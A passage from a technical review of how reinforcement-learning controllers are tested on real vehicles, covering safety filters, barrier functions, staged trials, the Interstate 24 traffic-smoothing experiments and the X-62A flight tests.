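Here e is the error in the pitch or roll rate, u is the control effort, and Q and R set their relative importance. For pitch, Q was 50 and R was 1. For roll, rudder effort carried 200 times the penalty of aileron effort. The discount factor was only 0.4, so an error five steps ahead counted about 1% as much as a present one.

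The algorithm approximates V with a quadratic function of the state and improves its coefficients from the errors it measures. With a linear model and a quadratic cost, a formula gives the best movement, so the controller doesn't have to find it by trying random actions. The controller also has far fewer numbers to learn than a neural network, which is a large part of why a minute can be enough.

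### From a software model to the Citation

Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, describe the checks before the flights. They first ran the controller against a detailed software model of the Citation. They then converted the controller to the C code that would run on the aircraft and repeated the tests. They also planned a hardware-in-the-loop test, with a simulated aircraft connected to the real-time control system, but had no version of the aircraft model that would connect to it.

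They then ran ground tests in the parked aircraft, where they checked the sensor readings, sent dummy commands to the actuators and made sure that the flight computer could handle the calculations. These are apparently the hardware-in-the-loop tests mentioned in the journal paper. Tests in a parked aircraft cannot show how a learning controller behaves when its own commands change the motion it is learning from. The first test to combine the real hardware with a moving aircraft seems to have been in flight.

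The team searched in simulation for the conditions under which the controller performed worst. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the worst cases found so far, varied properties such as the centre of gravity, rotational inertia and the strength of the control surfaces, most by no more than 10% in either direction. The team then adjusted Q to improve the controller's response in the worst case.

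The controller began each trial with no learned model of the aircraft, because the team reset everything it had learned after every trial. But people had chosen the controller's settings using a good simulator of the same aircraft, so the claim that it flew without prior knowledge of the aircraft needs qualification.

In the first fully successful trial, the elevator made a fixed series of movements for 20 seconds while the computer estimated the model. The controller then took over and practised for 40 seconds, updating its cost estimate in the last five. From 60 to 100 seconds it followed new commands without learning anything further. After ten such trials, half of which failed, the team changed to continuous learning, in which the controller kept updating its model and its cost estimate as it flew.

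| Flights | Trials | Marked as failed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | Two models with inverted values; one oscillating roll response; one departure from level flight |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 | Too little time to learn the model |
| December 2023 | 15 | 2 | Flaps moved to 40° and back during learning |

The inverted models were the most dangerous error. When a model has the elevator's effect reversed, the controller pushes the nose away from the target, and pushes harder as the error grows. Continuous learning did much better, with two failures in the remaining 26 trials, but the team had also learned from the early flights, so the change of method may not explain all of the improvement. The marking was also generous in places, as two pitch trials passed despite an oscillating response.

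The flap tests come closest to the controller's intended purpose. The controller coped, with slight oscillations, when the pilots set the flaps to 40 degrees before switching it on. When they moved the flaps from 0 to 15 to 40 degrees and back while it was flying, it failed both times. It handled smaller changes in flight, including lowering and raising the landing gear. Learning an unfamiliar aircraft from the beginning is evidently easier than keeping control while the aircraft changes, which a real fault would require.

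The team had written 15 specifications and marked 11 as checked, including reproducible results, changes of configuration and stable continuous learning. The other four were turbulence and wind, the quality of the response (such as overshoot and the time to reach a command), engine failure, and how the aircraft feels to a pilot. The flights show that a learning controller can work on a large aircraft in calm, prepared trials, but they provide no direct evidence that it could rescue one after an engine failure, and certifying a controller that changes in flight is a separate problem.

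### A correction for a ship's controller

Engineers can reduce the amount of learning further by keeping a conventional controller and letting the algorithm adjust a small part of it. Amarappulige, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Nonlinear Model Predictive Controller for Autonomous Surface Vessels Using Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a 1:45 model of an offshore supply ship. The model, 1.9 metres long and 83 kilograms, had to follow a figure of eight in an indoor basin in St John's, Newfoundland.

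Its model predictive controller chose each plan by minimising

w₁ + Σ Q(X_k − X_k,path)² + w₂(X_N − X_N,path)² + Σ P(U_k − U_k+1)²

X is the ship's predicted position, heading and speeds, X_path is where it should be, and U is the thruster command. The first sum penalises departures from the path, the w₂ term penalises the error at the end of the plan, and the last sum penalises abrupt commands. Reinforcement learning adjusted only w₁ and w₂. Since w₁ is the same for every plan, it does not affect the choice of plan, so the ship's behaviour depended on a single learned number, w₂.

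The team planned to let the ship learn over repeated laps in the basin. But the motion-tracking system lost track of it in some areas, so the ship could not complete the figure. Starting positions varied, conditions differed from day to day, and the team had limited time in the facility. The team moved the training into simulation, where the ship made 20,000 steps, equivalent to 40 laps. At 0.2 metres per second, each lap in the basin would have taken more than eight minutes, and all 40 would have taken more than five and a half hours of uninterrupted sailing.

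In the basin, the controller trained in simulation averaged 12% less error than the conventional one over several runs. The version trained in the basin improved less. Amarappulige and colleagues take this as evidence for training offline, but the basin version never completed a full lap, so the difference may come from how much training each version had.

The 12% measures the gap between the ship's actual state and the state the controller had predicted, so it doesn't show that the ship stayed closer to its path. The learned number doesn't change the prediction model, so the gap probably shrank because the controller chose manoeuvres that the model predicts better. The team did not test the ship in wind or waves, where those predictions would be hardest.

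## Overriding unsafe actions during learning

On the Renault Twizy, the safety driver decided when to intervene as the policy learned. A safety filter, a software component separate from the policy, can do part of that job. It checks each proposed action before the vehicle executes it and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state.

At every step, the policy proposes an action, and a safety filter uses a model of the vehicle to predict the resulting state. If that state is acceptable, the filter passes the action unchanged. Otherwise it adjusts the action or hands control to a simpler backup controller that the engineers already trust. Even a randomly initialised policy can then drive without crashing, if the model is accurate and the filter can correctly identify acceptable states.

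### States from which the vehicle can still be saved

The filter has to keep the vehicle inside the viability kernel, the set of states from which some sequence of actions can keep it safe indefinitely. Checking only that the next state is free of collisions is not enough. A car driving at a wall at 20 metres per second may still be one metre away in the next state, but by then no command can prevent the crash.

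Evans and colleagues calculated a viability kernel for their one-tenth-scale racing car. They divided the track map into squares of 2.5 centimetres, the car's direction into 41 angles and its steering into nine positions. The calculation starts with K₀, all the states on the track, and repeats

K_i+1 = { x in K_i : at least one steering position leads from x to a state in K_i }

The first pass removes states from which every steering position takes the car off the track. The next pass removes states that lead only to those, and the process repeats until there are no more states to remove. The car drove at a constant speed and could not brake, so the process removes any state in which the car is too close to a wall to turn away.

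This method soon becomes impractical. Each square metre of track has 65,600 combinations of position and direction, and adding 20 possible speeds would raise that to 1.3 million. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit for such exact calculations at about six continuous state variables.

Beyond that, engineers can train a neural network to approximate the kernel, but they have no exact answer to check it against. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), which includes tests on an experimental drive-by-wire vehicle, uses a larger network with more training as the reference for judging its learned filters.

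### Barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the list of states with a formula, h(s), which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter allows an action only if

h(next) ≥ (1 − α) h(now), with α between 0 and 1

so each step can use up at most a fraction α of the remaining margin. Suppose h is a slow boat's distance from a quay, the boat is 10 metres away and α is 0.1. It may come one metre closer in the first step, 0.9 metres in the next, and so on. After k steps, h is still at least (1 − α)ᵏ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

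If the proposed action breaks this condition, the filter looks for the closest action that meets it. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a version whose solution is a simple formula, fast enough to run on thousands of simulated robots at once. Suppose a robot may approach a wall at no more than 1 metre per second, and the policy proposes 2 metres per second towards the wall and 1 along it. The filter halves the speed towards the wall and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

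Distance is a poor choice of h for a heavy vehicle. As *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) points out, a positive h doesn't guarantee that any action within the vehicle's limits can meet the condition. For a car braking in a straight line, a better choice is

h = d − v²/(2μg)

where d is the distance to the obstacle and the second term is the car's stopping distance. Under full braking, both terms shrink by the same amount, so h stays constant. The car can therefore always meet the condition as long as h starts at zero or above, and those states are exactly the viability kernel for straight-line braking.

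### Predictive filters, masks and backup controllers

A predictive filter plans a short series of actions instead of checking only the next state. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used one on a small simulated drone. The filter planned 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead, fifty times a second. It kept the first action as close as possible to the policy's proposal. Every predicted state had to stay within the limits despite a set amount of model error, and the plan had to end in a region where a simple controller could keep the drone safe. The drone carried out only the first action before the filter planned again. This computation made each training step about five times slower.

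A predictive filter cannot guarantee safety after its plan ends unless the plan finishes in a safe region. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) describes a simpler filter that simulates several steering rates a short way ahead and picks the permitted one closest to the policy's choice. When the simulated car started up to 4.2 metres off its path, the filter intervened often but did not prevent every departure from the corridor. The paper presents the filter as a practical aid, not a formal safety certificate.

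An action mask removes unsafe options before the policy chooses. It suits policies with a short list of actions, such as the 18 headings of the 17-ton vessel in *Sim2Sea*. The vehicle always carries out the action the policy chose, which makes learning simpler. But the program has to check every option at each step, and it needs a fallback for when no option is safe.

The simplest method switches fully to the backup controller when the policy's action would take the system out of the safe set. The safe set is then limited to states the backup controller can handle. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) notes that the filter is conservative if the backup controller is cautious or is known to work only in a small region.

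The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) identifies another weakness, which is that these filters often test whether the backup manoeuvre would work, not whether the policy's own plan would. If the backup manoeuvre is to stop in a straight line and the policy intends to steer round a parked van, the filter brakes as soon as the car is about to run out of stopping distance, even if there is plenty of room to pass.

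The choice of filter also affects learning. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents on simulated pendulum and spacecraft-docking tasks. Agents trained with a filter that switches to a backup controller performed more consistently when tested without the filter than agents trained with one that makes the smallest possible correction. They attribute this to the wider variety of states an agent experiences when the filter doesn't intervene until the last moment.

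### A small car that learned without crashing

Evans and colleagues used switching to train their racing car on the real track from random initial weights. The policy received 20 lidar distances and chose a steering angle ten times a second, while the car drove at a constant 2 metres per second. The supervisor predicted the next state and looked it up in the viability kernel. If the state was unsafe, a conventional controller steered the car towards the centre line instead.

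The only reward signal was a penalty of 1 for each intervention. An intervention also ended the episode for the learning algorithm, although the car kept driving. Training took two laps, about 800 steps. The car stopped after every 20 steps to update its network, and the whole process took about ten minutes, with no crashes. The supervisor intervened at almost every step at first but rarely by the end.

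The team then removed the supervisor and compared the policy with one that had trained for 30,000 steps in simulation. The table shows how both policies drove the real car on the training track and on a smaller track that neither had trained on.

| Measure | Training track: simulation / real car | New track: simulation / real car |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven (m) | 65.7 / 61.6 | 18.8 / 17.3 |
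| Mean steering angle (rad) | 0.22 / 0.06 | 0.31 / 0.09 |
| Total curvature (per m) | 207.5 / 86.3 | 86.6 / 49.3 |

The policy trained on the car took a shorter, smoother path than the other policy, which swerved and nearly hit the boundary. Evans and colleagues attribute this to bypassing the sim-to-real gap, but their results don't establish that. The supervised policy was also much smoother in simulation, where there is no such gap, with a total curvature of 34.2 on the training track compared with 274.6 for the other policy. The two policies had different rewards too. A fairer comparison would train a policy in simulation with the same supervisor and penalty, then run it on the real car.

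Crash-free training also doesn't guarantee a crash-free policy. In separate simulated tests without the supervisor on four tracks, policies trained with it completed more laps than conventionally trained ones. But on one track they still failed to complete 5% of laps, compared with 30% for the conventional policies.

*Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) combined several of these safeguards. An unmanned ground vehicle started from 24 human demonstrations and continued learning on two obstacle layouts. A barrier function and a predictive controller protected it throughout. The researchers then froze the policy and tested it on a cornering layout that they had not used for the demonstrations, for training or for choosing the final version.

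### A learner with a physics-based teacher

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) uses the backup controller to teach the policy as well as to protect the machine. The learner is a neural network that trains by trial and error to do the task well. The teacher is a controller built from a physics model and used only for safety. A third component, the trigger, switches control between them based on the measured state.

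The learner operates within limits stricter than the true safety limits. Suppose a robot's speed must stay within 0.5 metres per second of its target, and the learner's limit is 60% of that. The teacher takes over when the error reaches 0.3 metres per second. The remaining 0.2 metres per second allows time to compute a response and for the motors to act. The teacher must bring the robot back within the learner's limits in a set number of steps, and the learner then resumes control.

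When the teacher takes over, the computer updates a linear model of the robot from the latest sensor readings. It then calculates a matrix F for the control law

a = F(s − s*)

where s is the robot's state and s* is a target between the state at takeover and the normal operating point. The computer chooses F so that the robot stays within its safety limits without demanding more than its motors can deliver.

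The learner also trains on recordings of the teacher's recoveries, and their share of each training batch grows as the robot approaches its limits. The share depends on V, a measure of the state that is 0 at the normal operating point and reaches 1 near the safety limits. In the paper's example, a batch of five has three samples from the teacher and two from the learner when V is 0.5, and all five come from the teacher when V is 1. This keeps the learner training on close calls, which are rare among thousands of steps of ordinary walking.

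Mao and colleagues tested Real-DRL on a real four-legged robot. They first trained the learner in simulation at a target speed of 0.6 metres per second, then let it learn on the robot at 0.35 metres per second. A comparison policy, trained with randomised friction and delays, broke the safety limits when run on the robot, with or without further training there. Real-DRL stayed within the limits, even when the team kicked or pushed the robot or dropped a load of about two kilograms on its back. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the learner also walked safely in a demonstration with the teacher switched off.

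In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot learned from scratch on uneven, partly icy ground. With Real-DRL, the robot reached all four waypoints in 45.3 seconds. With the teacher alone, it took 55.5 seconds and used more energy. With four other methods, it fell or hit something, but the published comparison gives only one outcome per method, which is too little to estimate failure rates. In the third test, a cart balanced a pole, and the teacher rarely had to intervene after 50 episodes. None of the tests used a car, boat or aircraft.

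The safety proof assumes that the difference between the teacher's model and reality stays below a known limit. Sudden snow, for example, could break this assumption, so Mao and colleagues added a mechanism that estimates the difference during operation and compensates for it as far as the available grip allows.

### A working filter with the wrong friction

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second and its filter assumes a friction coefficient of 0.9. The braking distance is

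v²/(2μg) = 20² / (2 × 0.9 × 9.81) = 22.7 metres

The filter therefore lets the policy drive on until the obstacle is 22.7 metres away and then brakes as hard as the tyres allow. If the road is wet and the true coefficient is 0.5, the car needs 40.8 metres to stop. After 22.7 metres, its speed is

√(20² − 2 × 0.5 × 9.81 × 22.7) = 13.3 metres per second

so it hits the obstacle at 48 km/h, with 44% of its original kinetic energy.

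Every part of the filter worked as designed. When it started to brake, it calculated h as 0, but the true value was −18.1. The car had left the real viability kernel 18 metres earlier, while the filter was still passing the policy's actions. The weak deceleration would reveal the error almost at once, but too late for the car to stop. A filter that assumed 0.5 on every road would prevent this crash but would also brake 18 metres too early on a dry road.

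Engineers can design a filter to handle the worst case within a range of model errors, but they have to choose the range. In tests on a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured errors of up to 0.1267 between the drone's state and the model's one-step prediction. They set the filter's allowance at only 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations, because the measurements contained many outliers. This made the filter less restrictive, but its guarantee no longer covered the largest errors they had measured.

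*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) describes a test of a safety filter on a full-size electric car. On a closed test area, a professional driver tried to steer the car out of a marked corridor, and the filter often reversed the steering near the edge. It kept the car inside even when the researchers deliberately gave it wrong friction values. In simulation, the filter first failed at assumed friction values of 0.72 and 1.12, which the researchers did not try on the car. The car test therefore shows that the filter tolerates moderate errors, but not where it would start to fail on a real surface.

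### Policies that depend on their filters

A filter can keep the policy from learning to avoid bad actions because it prevents their consequences. If the policy steers toward a wall and the filter turns the car away, the car keeps earning reward, so training does little to discourage steering toward walls.

Yang and colleagues measured this effect in a simple simulation where a robot had to reach a goal among obstacles. A policy trained with a filter succeeded in 98.8% of 1,000 random layouts with the filter on, but only 38.7% with it off. A policy trained without a filter or any extra safety reward succeeded in 51.4%.

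One remedy is to penalise the policy for each correction. A common form of the reward is

r′ = r − w ‖a_proposed − a_executed‖²

where w sets the strength of the penalty. When Yang and colleagues added a similar penalty, success without the filter rose to 92.7%. But a policy trained with the penalty and no filter did almost as well, at 91.9%. In this task, the filter's main benefit was to prevent collisions during training.

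The penalty has to be strong enough for a policy to score well without the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250. With a penalty weight of w = 1, the average score was 214.1 with the filter and 31.2 without it. With w = 10, the average was 210.7 in both cases, although the scores varied much more without the filter. Every policy they tested broke some of the safety limits without the filter.

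Hamilton and colleagues found that policies trained with a safety filter only sometimes come to depend on it, partly by chance. In two-dimensional docking, one group of agents succeeded 92% of the time with the filter and 34% without it. Penalising agents when the filter intervened narrowed the gap in that task, to 73% with the filter and 46% without it, and eliminated it in three-dimensional docking. Even after training with a penalty, engineers therefore need to test the policy with and without the filter, preferably in simulation first.

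The filter can also stay in place permanently. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), each robot's policy uses the same filter during and after training, so it learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. This also reduces chattering, in which a policy keeps pushing against the filter and makes the vehicle jerk back and forth. The policy's dependence on the filter then matters less in normal operation, but if a fault disables the filter, the policy might not be able to drive safely by itself.

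### Filters that block useful experience

A filter can also prevent the policy from learning something useful. If the filter always brakes 40.8 metres from an obstacle, the policy can't learn to brake at 23 metres on a dry road.

Oh and colleagues prove that this loss can be avoided. They consider a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action could take the vehicle out of the largest possible safe set. The best safe policy never proposes such an action, so the filter never changes its actions and the learning algorithm can still find that policy. No other policy can do better by relying on the filter, because every action the filter lets through was already available to a safe policy. Training with the filter can therefore eventually match the performance of the best safe policy.

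The proof requires that a perfect filter exists, that it stays in place after training, that every episode starts in a safe state and that the vehicle's dynamics don't change. It doesn't guarantee fast learning. In two simulated driving tasks, a filter that checked each action by simulating a fallback manoeuvre allowed no violations across five training runs per task. The policies earned at least as much reward as those trained without a filter. But the simulated car could always make itself safe by stopping, which an aircraft in flight can't do. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations.

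The objection therefore still applies to real filters to the extent that they are stricter than necessary. Engineers can relax a filter as they collect better measurements, for example by narrowing its range of friction values after braking tests.

Blocking dangerous experience can also speed up learning, because the policy spends less time in states it should never visit. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues combined a filter, a correction penalty and safe starting positions. Their policies reached 80% of their final score ten times faster than with standard training. The share of training steps that broke a safety limit fell from 82.8% to 0.22%. Some violations remained because the team softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution.

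A filter may not be worth using where exploration can do no harm. In Hamilton and colleagues' simulations, training without a filter and penalising violations instead was consistently among the best methods.

### Acting on a false state

A filter relies on the sensors' estimate of the vehicle's state, which can differ from the true state. Suppose the friction in the braking example really is 0.9, but the sensors overestimate the distance to the obstacle by three metres. The filter starts braking when the obstacle is only 19.7 metres away, and the car hits it at 7.3 metres per second, or 26 km/h.

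If the sensors miss an obstacle, the filter will not stop the car from hitting it. The kernel for the small racing car was computed from a fixed map, so it would not have accounted for a box left on the track. The supervisor also depended on the car's estimate of its own position, so an error of a few centimetres would have made it look up the wrong state.

Many experiments avoid this problem in ways that are not possible for a car in traffic. Hamilton and colleagues assumed that the agent and the filter knew the full state, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tracked their real drone with a motion-capture system.

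Engineers can subtract errors of a known size from h, so an uncertainty of three metres makes the car brake three metres earlier. This doesn't help with an object that the sensors never detect. Giving the filter its own sensors can help, because a blind spot in a shared camera can lead the policy to choose a dangerous action and the filter to approve it. A person who can take over adds a check that doesn't depend on the vehicle's sensors.

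Yang and colleagues used their filter only during training in simulation, where the exact state is available. They then ran the trained policies on a humanoid robot without a filter, partly because noisy state estimates make filters unreliable on real machines. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. Running without a filter prevents false corrections but removes the last check on the policy's actions. The approach is also unsuitable for a vehicle that learns by exploring on the road or water.

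If a false alarm, such as a radar ghost, makes the filter brake, the penalty for corrections teaches the policy to avoid a sensible action. Repeated ghosts near the same bridge could teach a boat to avoid a safe channel.

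## Staged trials with human supervision

A safety filter can let through a dangerous action if its model is wrong or its sensors miss an obstacle. Engineers limit the harm from such failures by testing a policy in stages that come progressively closer to real traffic, with a person ready to take control.

### What each stage can reveal

At each stage, engineers replace some simulated parts of the test with real ones. If a new fault appears, the cause is probably in the parts they just changed.

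| Stage | What is real | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software test | The policy's code | Wrong units, extreme commands, bad reactions to a braking car | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | The control computer too | Late calculations, lost messages, errors in converted code | Wrong tyre, water or actuator models |
| Closed site | The whole vehicle | Slow actuators, sensor errors, poor grip | Unexpected behaviour by other people |
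| Restricted public operation | The vehicle and the traffic | Cut-ins, unusual road users, radar that loses a car on a bend | Rare events and conditions outside the trial's limits |

Teams can't always follow this order. The engineers who flew the learning controller on the Citation jet had no aircraft model that would connect to the flight computer, so they tested the computer in the parked aircraft.

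Once the whole vehicle is moving, the team also sets a geographic limit to keep it on roads or water that the team has inspected. Software usually enforces this limit using the vehicle's own position estimate, so the vehicle can cross the limit if the estimate is wrong.

A speed limit gives people more time to react and makes collisions less severe, since halving the speed cuts the kinetic energy to a quarter. But it also restricts what the trial can show; for instance, driving a van at no more than 15 km/h gives almost no information about how its policy would handle sliding tyres.

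A remote stop lets someone outside an uncrewed vehicle halt it. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, the operator takes a second to react and the radio link adds half a second, the car covers 15 metres before it starts to brake. The vehicle also needs a safe response of its own for when the link fails. Stopping is reasonable for a car on a test track, but an aircraft can't stop, and a boat that stops in a shipping lane becomes an obstacle.

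Abort criteria are conditions, written down before the trial, that require the crew to end a run. Examples are a gap of less than one second to the car in front and a position estimate that jumps by more than a metre. Without these criteria, a crew short of time may let a doubtful run continue.

Finally, the team freezes all the software, including the network's weights, the safety filter and all their settings, for the whole stage so that every result applies to one known version.

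### Traffic smoothing on Interstate 24

A stop-and-go wave starts when one driver brakes and the driver behind brakes slightly harder, so the braking gets stronger as it passes back along the road. A car that leaves a larger gap and brakes gently can absorb part of the wave. Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues (2024), in *From Sim to Real*, trained a policy to do this on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee.

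They recorded 772 kilometres of human driving on a 14.5-kilometre stretch of the road. In their simulator, the leading car replays one of these recordings, the policy drives the next car, and at least five simulated human drivers follow. The simulator has only one lane, so no cars cut in.

The policy observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, then chooses an acceleration. The reward at each step is

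r = 1 − E − 0.002a² − 2P

where E is fuel use in gallons per hour and a is the acceleration. P is 1 if the gap is under 7 metres, over 120 metres or less than one second of driving, and 0 otherwise. Without P, the car could save the most fuel by stopping in the road.

Because of the penalty, the policy rarely let the gap exceed 120 metres in training, and it behaved badly when the gap was much larger. At high speed with more than 150 metres of clear road ahead, it slowed down. Such gaps can open suddenly in real traffic when the car in front changes lanes, and the radar reports 250 metres whenever it detects no car at all. The team therefore blended the policy's output with a fixed acceleration of 0.75 metres per second squared:

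a = (1 − c) a_policy + 0.75c, with c = 1/(1 + e^(−(h − 120)/10))

where h is the gap in metres. At 90 metres c is 0.05, so the policy is almost fully in charge. At 150 metres c is 0.95, so the fixed acceleration takes over. Further rules cap the speed at 35 metres per second and brake when the predicted time to a collision falls below 6.5 seconds.

A safety filter called FollowerStopper then checks the resulting speed. It leaves the speed unchanged when the gap is large, lowers it towards that of the car in front as the gap shrinks, and commands a stop when the gap is too small. The gap at which each response begins is

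Δx_k = Δx_k⁰ + (Δv)²/(2d_k)

where Δx_k⁰ is a fixed distance, Δv is how much slower the car in front is moving, and d_k is a chosen rate of braking. With a d_k of 1 metre per second squared, approaching a car 5 metres per second too fast makes the response begin 12.5 metres earlier.

Lichtle, Vinitsky and colleagues (2022) first reported this work in *Deploying Traffic Smoothing Cruise Controllers Learned from Trajectory Data*, where they wrote that the filter allows for "total avoidance of a collision" with the car in front. In *From Sim to Real*, they acknowledged that nobody can fully guarantee safety in real conditions. They told their drivers to switch the system off whenever they had any doubt about it.

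The team tested the policy and its safety layers in four steps before taking them into heavy traffic:

- In the simulator Gazebo, the policy followed a car that started and stopped abruptly, with different vehicle dynamics from those in training.
- A real car followed a simulated "ghost" car, so a failure would cause only a virtual crash. This tested the real car's response to commands but not its radar.
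- On a fast road with little traffic, the policy used real radar data while a passenger read its chosen speeds aloud to the driver, who ignored any that seemed unsafe. This could expose bad choices but not faults in the automatic control of the car.
- The policy then controlled the car itself, again on a fast road with little traffic.

The four-car trial took place on 6 August 2021. Police helped a line of eleven cars onto the motorway. The learned policy controlled four of them, all Toyota RAV4s, and people drove the other seven. The policy was frozen, so the cars did not learn on the road. The team reported no safety problems in any of the three runs. Other drivers cut in, but the RAV4s mostly stayed about three seconds behind the car in front, as they did when the team replayed the same traffic in simulation. This is good evidence that the simple simulator predicted how the policy would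 drive that morning.

The evidence for fuel savings is much weaker. The reported 8% improvement in the controlled car's fuel economy comes from replaying the trial's traffic in simulation and comparing the policy with a formula for human driving. The team couldn't measure the saving on the road, and there was little congestion that day. The added rule for large gaps also mattered in the replays, where the acceleration of 0.75 metres per second squared appeared often, after cars in front had changed lanes.

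### How much time a driver has

For a later policy, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added information about traffic up to a kilometre ahead. They also published a rule that overrides the policy and brakes at 3 metres per second squared if

h / v_diff ≤ 6 seconds, with v_diff = (1 + 4/30)v + 1 − v_lead

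where v is the car's speed and v_lead is the speed of the car in front. The rule deliberately exaggerates the car's own speed. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, it treats the rear car as if it were doing 35, which requires a gap of 30 metres.

That gap isn't enough for every emergency. If the car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the rear car brakes at 3, they collide after about three and a half seconds, with a speed difference of 62 km/h. To prevent this, the driver of the rear car would have to be braking as hard as the car in front within about 1.7 seconds. The team adds a separate safety filter on real cars, but a driver who relaxes because the system usually works could easily miss that deadline.

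The fuel savings from this policy are also simulated. The headline figure of 15.4%, with the policy controlling 4% of cars, comes from the best of six test recordings. With lane changes included, the other five gave 6% to 9%. These figures are increases in miles per gallon, so 15.4% means about 13% less fuel for the same distance.

### The 100-car test

From 14 to 18 November 2022, a larger group that included many of the same researchers ran 100 cars on Interstate 24 in the morning rush hour. Nice, Bunting and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control*, report that the cars covered 22,752 miles in 1,022 hours. Drivers turned the experimental control on and off like ordinary cruise control, and relief drivers took over when others needed a break. A central server tracked the cars and kept a list of those allowed to use the control.

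At most 58 cars were under active control at once in the rush-hour direction. Between 7 and 9 a.m. on the last day, the fleet made up about 2.0% to 2.7% of the traffic. Nice and colleagues evaluate the equipment and the fleet, not the effect of any controller, so the mileage is not evidence that traffic flowed better.

Not all 100 cars drove on learned policies. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) states that reinforcement-learning controllers ran in the test, but *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a mixed fleet in which the type of controller depended on the model of car.

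The Toyota RAV4s accepted acceleration commands, and their basic controller was a set of formulas written by engineers:

a = min(a_safe, a_target, a_MPC)

The three values are the acceleration that keeps the car safe, the one that brings it to its target speed, and the one that anticipates what the car in front will do. The controller always uses the lowest. The safe value keeps the car near or below the speed

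v_safe = √( 2b( h − s₀ + v_lead²/(2b_lead) ) )

where s₀ is a safety distance, and b and b_lead are the strongest possible braking of the car and of the one in front. This is the highest speed from which the car could still stop behind a car that brakes as hard as it can.

On the Nissan Rogues and Cadillac XT5s, the software instead changed the settings of the manufacturer's adaptive cruise control, which maintained the distance to the car in front. Lee and colleagues link this approach to the project's work on reinforcement learning, so these were probably the cars that ran learned policies.

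The system also had a learned component outside the cars. A central planner sent target speeds to the fleet, and Lee and colleagues describe using reinforcement learning to work out where cars should slow down before a bottleneck. A RAV4 controlled by a hand-written formula could therefore be following a target speed that reinforcement learning had influenced.

### Learned agents in a fighter jet

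The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. Learned agents flew it in Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), in cooperation with the Air Force Test Pilot School.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* describes how the agents learned through "billions" of simulated runs in which they received rewards for good actions. They consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but nothing in their training discouraged them from overloading the airframe, just as the litter boat's reward has no term for swimmers. Engineers added airframe limits before the live flights.

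DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the agents' first flights on a real aircraft, in December 2022. Four organisations supplied agents, which flew the aircraft against simulated opponents with simulated weapons while a safety pilot stood by. The programme had planned to use smaller aircraft first but skipped that stage, which saved a year or more. The team found some differences from the simulated results but no major problems.

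In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The X-62A began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to offensive ones, including nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot who waits until the danger is obvious may react too late.

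An Air Force announcement by Kohler (2024), *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of almost 5,000 per flight. Kohler also says the pilots never had to use the safety switch in the dogfights. Defense News reports that the two pilots aboard never had to take over, although they switched between agents to compare them. Engineers sometimes loaded new software while the aircraft was in the air.

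These are all official claims, and outsiders have little data to check them against. Officials declined to say how often the X-62A won because, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that information is classified. The accounts also disagree about the 21 flights, which Defense News dates from December 2022 to September 2023 and Air & Space Forces Magazine places entirely before the dogfights. None of the accounts states how many engagements each agent flew or how often a pilot ended one early. The Interstate 24 team, by contrast, released its driving data, simulator and trained policy.

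Kohler also calls the programme the "first-ever use of machine-learning-based autonomy in flight-critical systems". The claim is true only if "autonomy" is defined narrowly, because the Citation's learning controller had already moved the aircraft's control surfaces in November 2022.

In June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing announced that Helsing's learned agent, Centaur, had flown another fighter, a Gripen E, three times with a pilot aboard. This too is the companies' own account.

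### When supervision fails

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. A car travelling at 70 km/h can stop in about three seconds on a dry road, so there was enough time to brake. But the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly.

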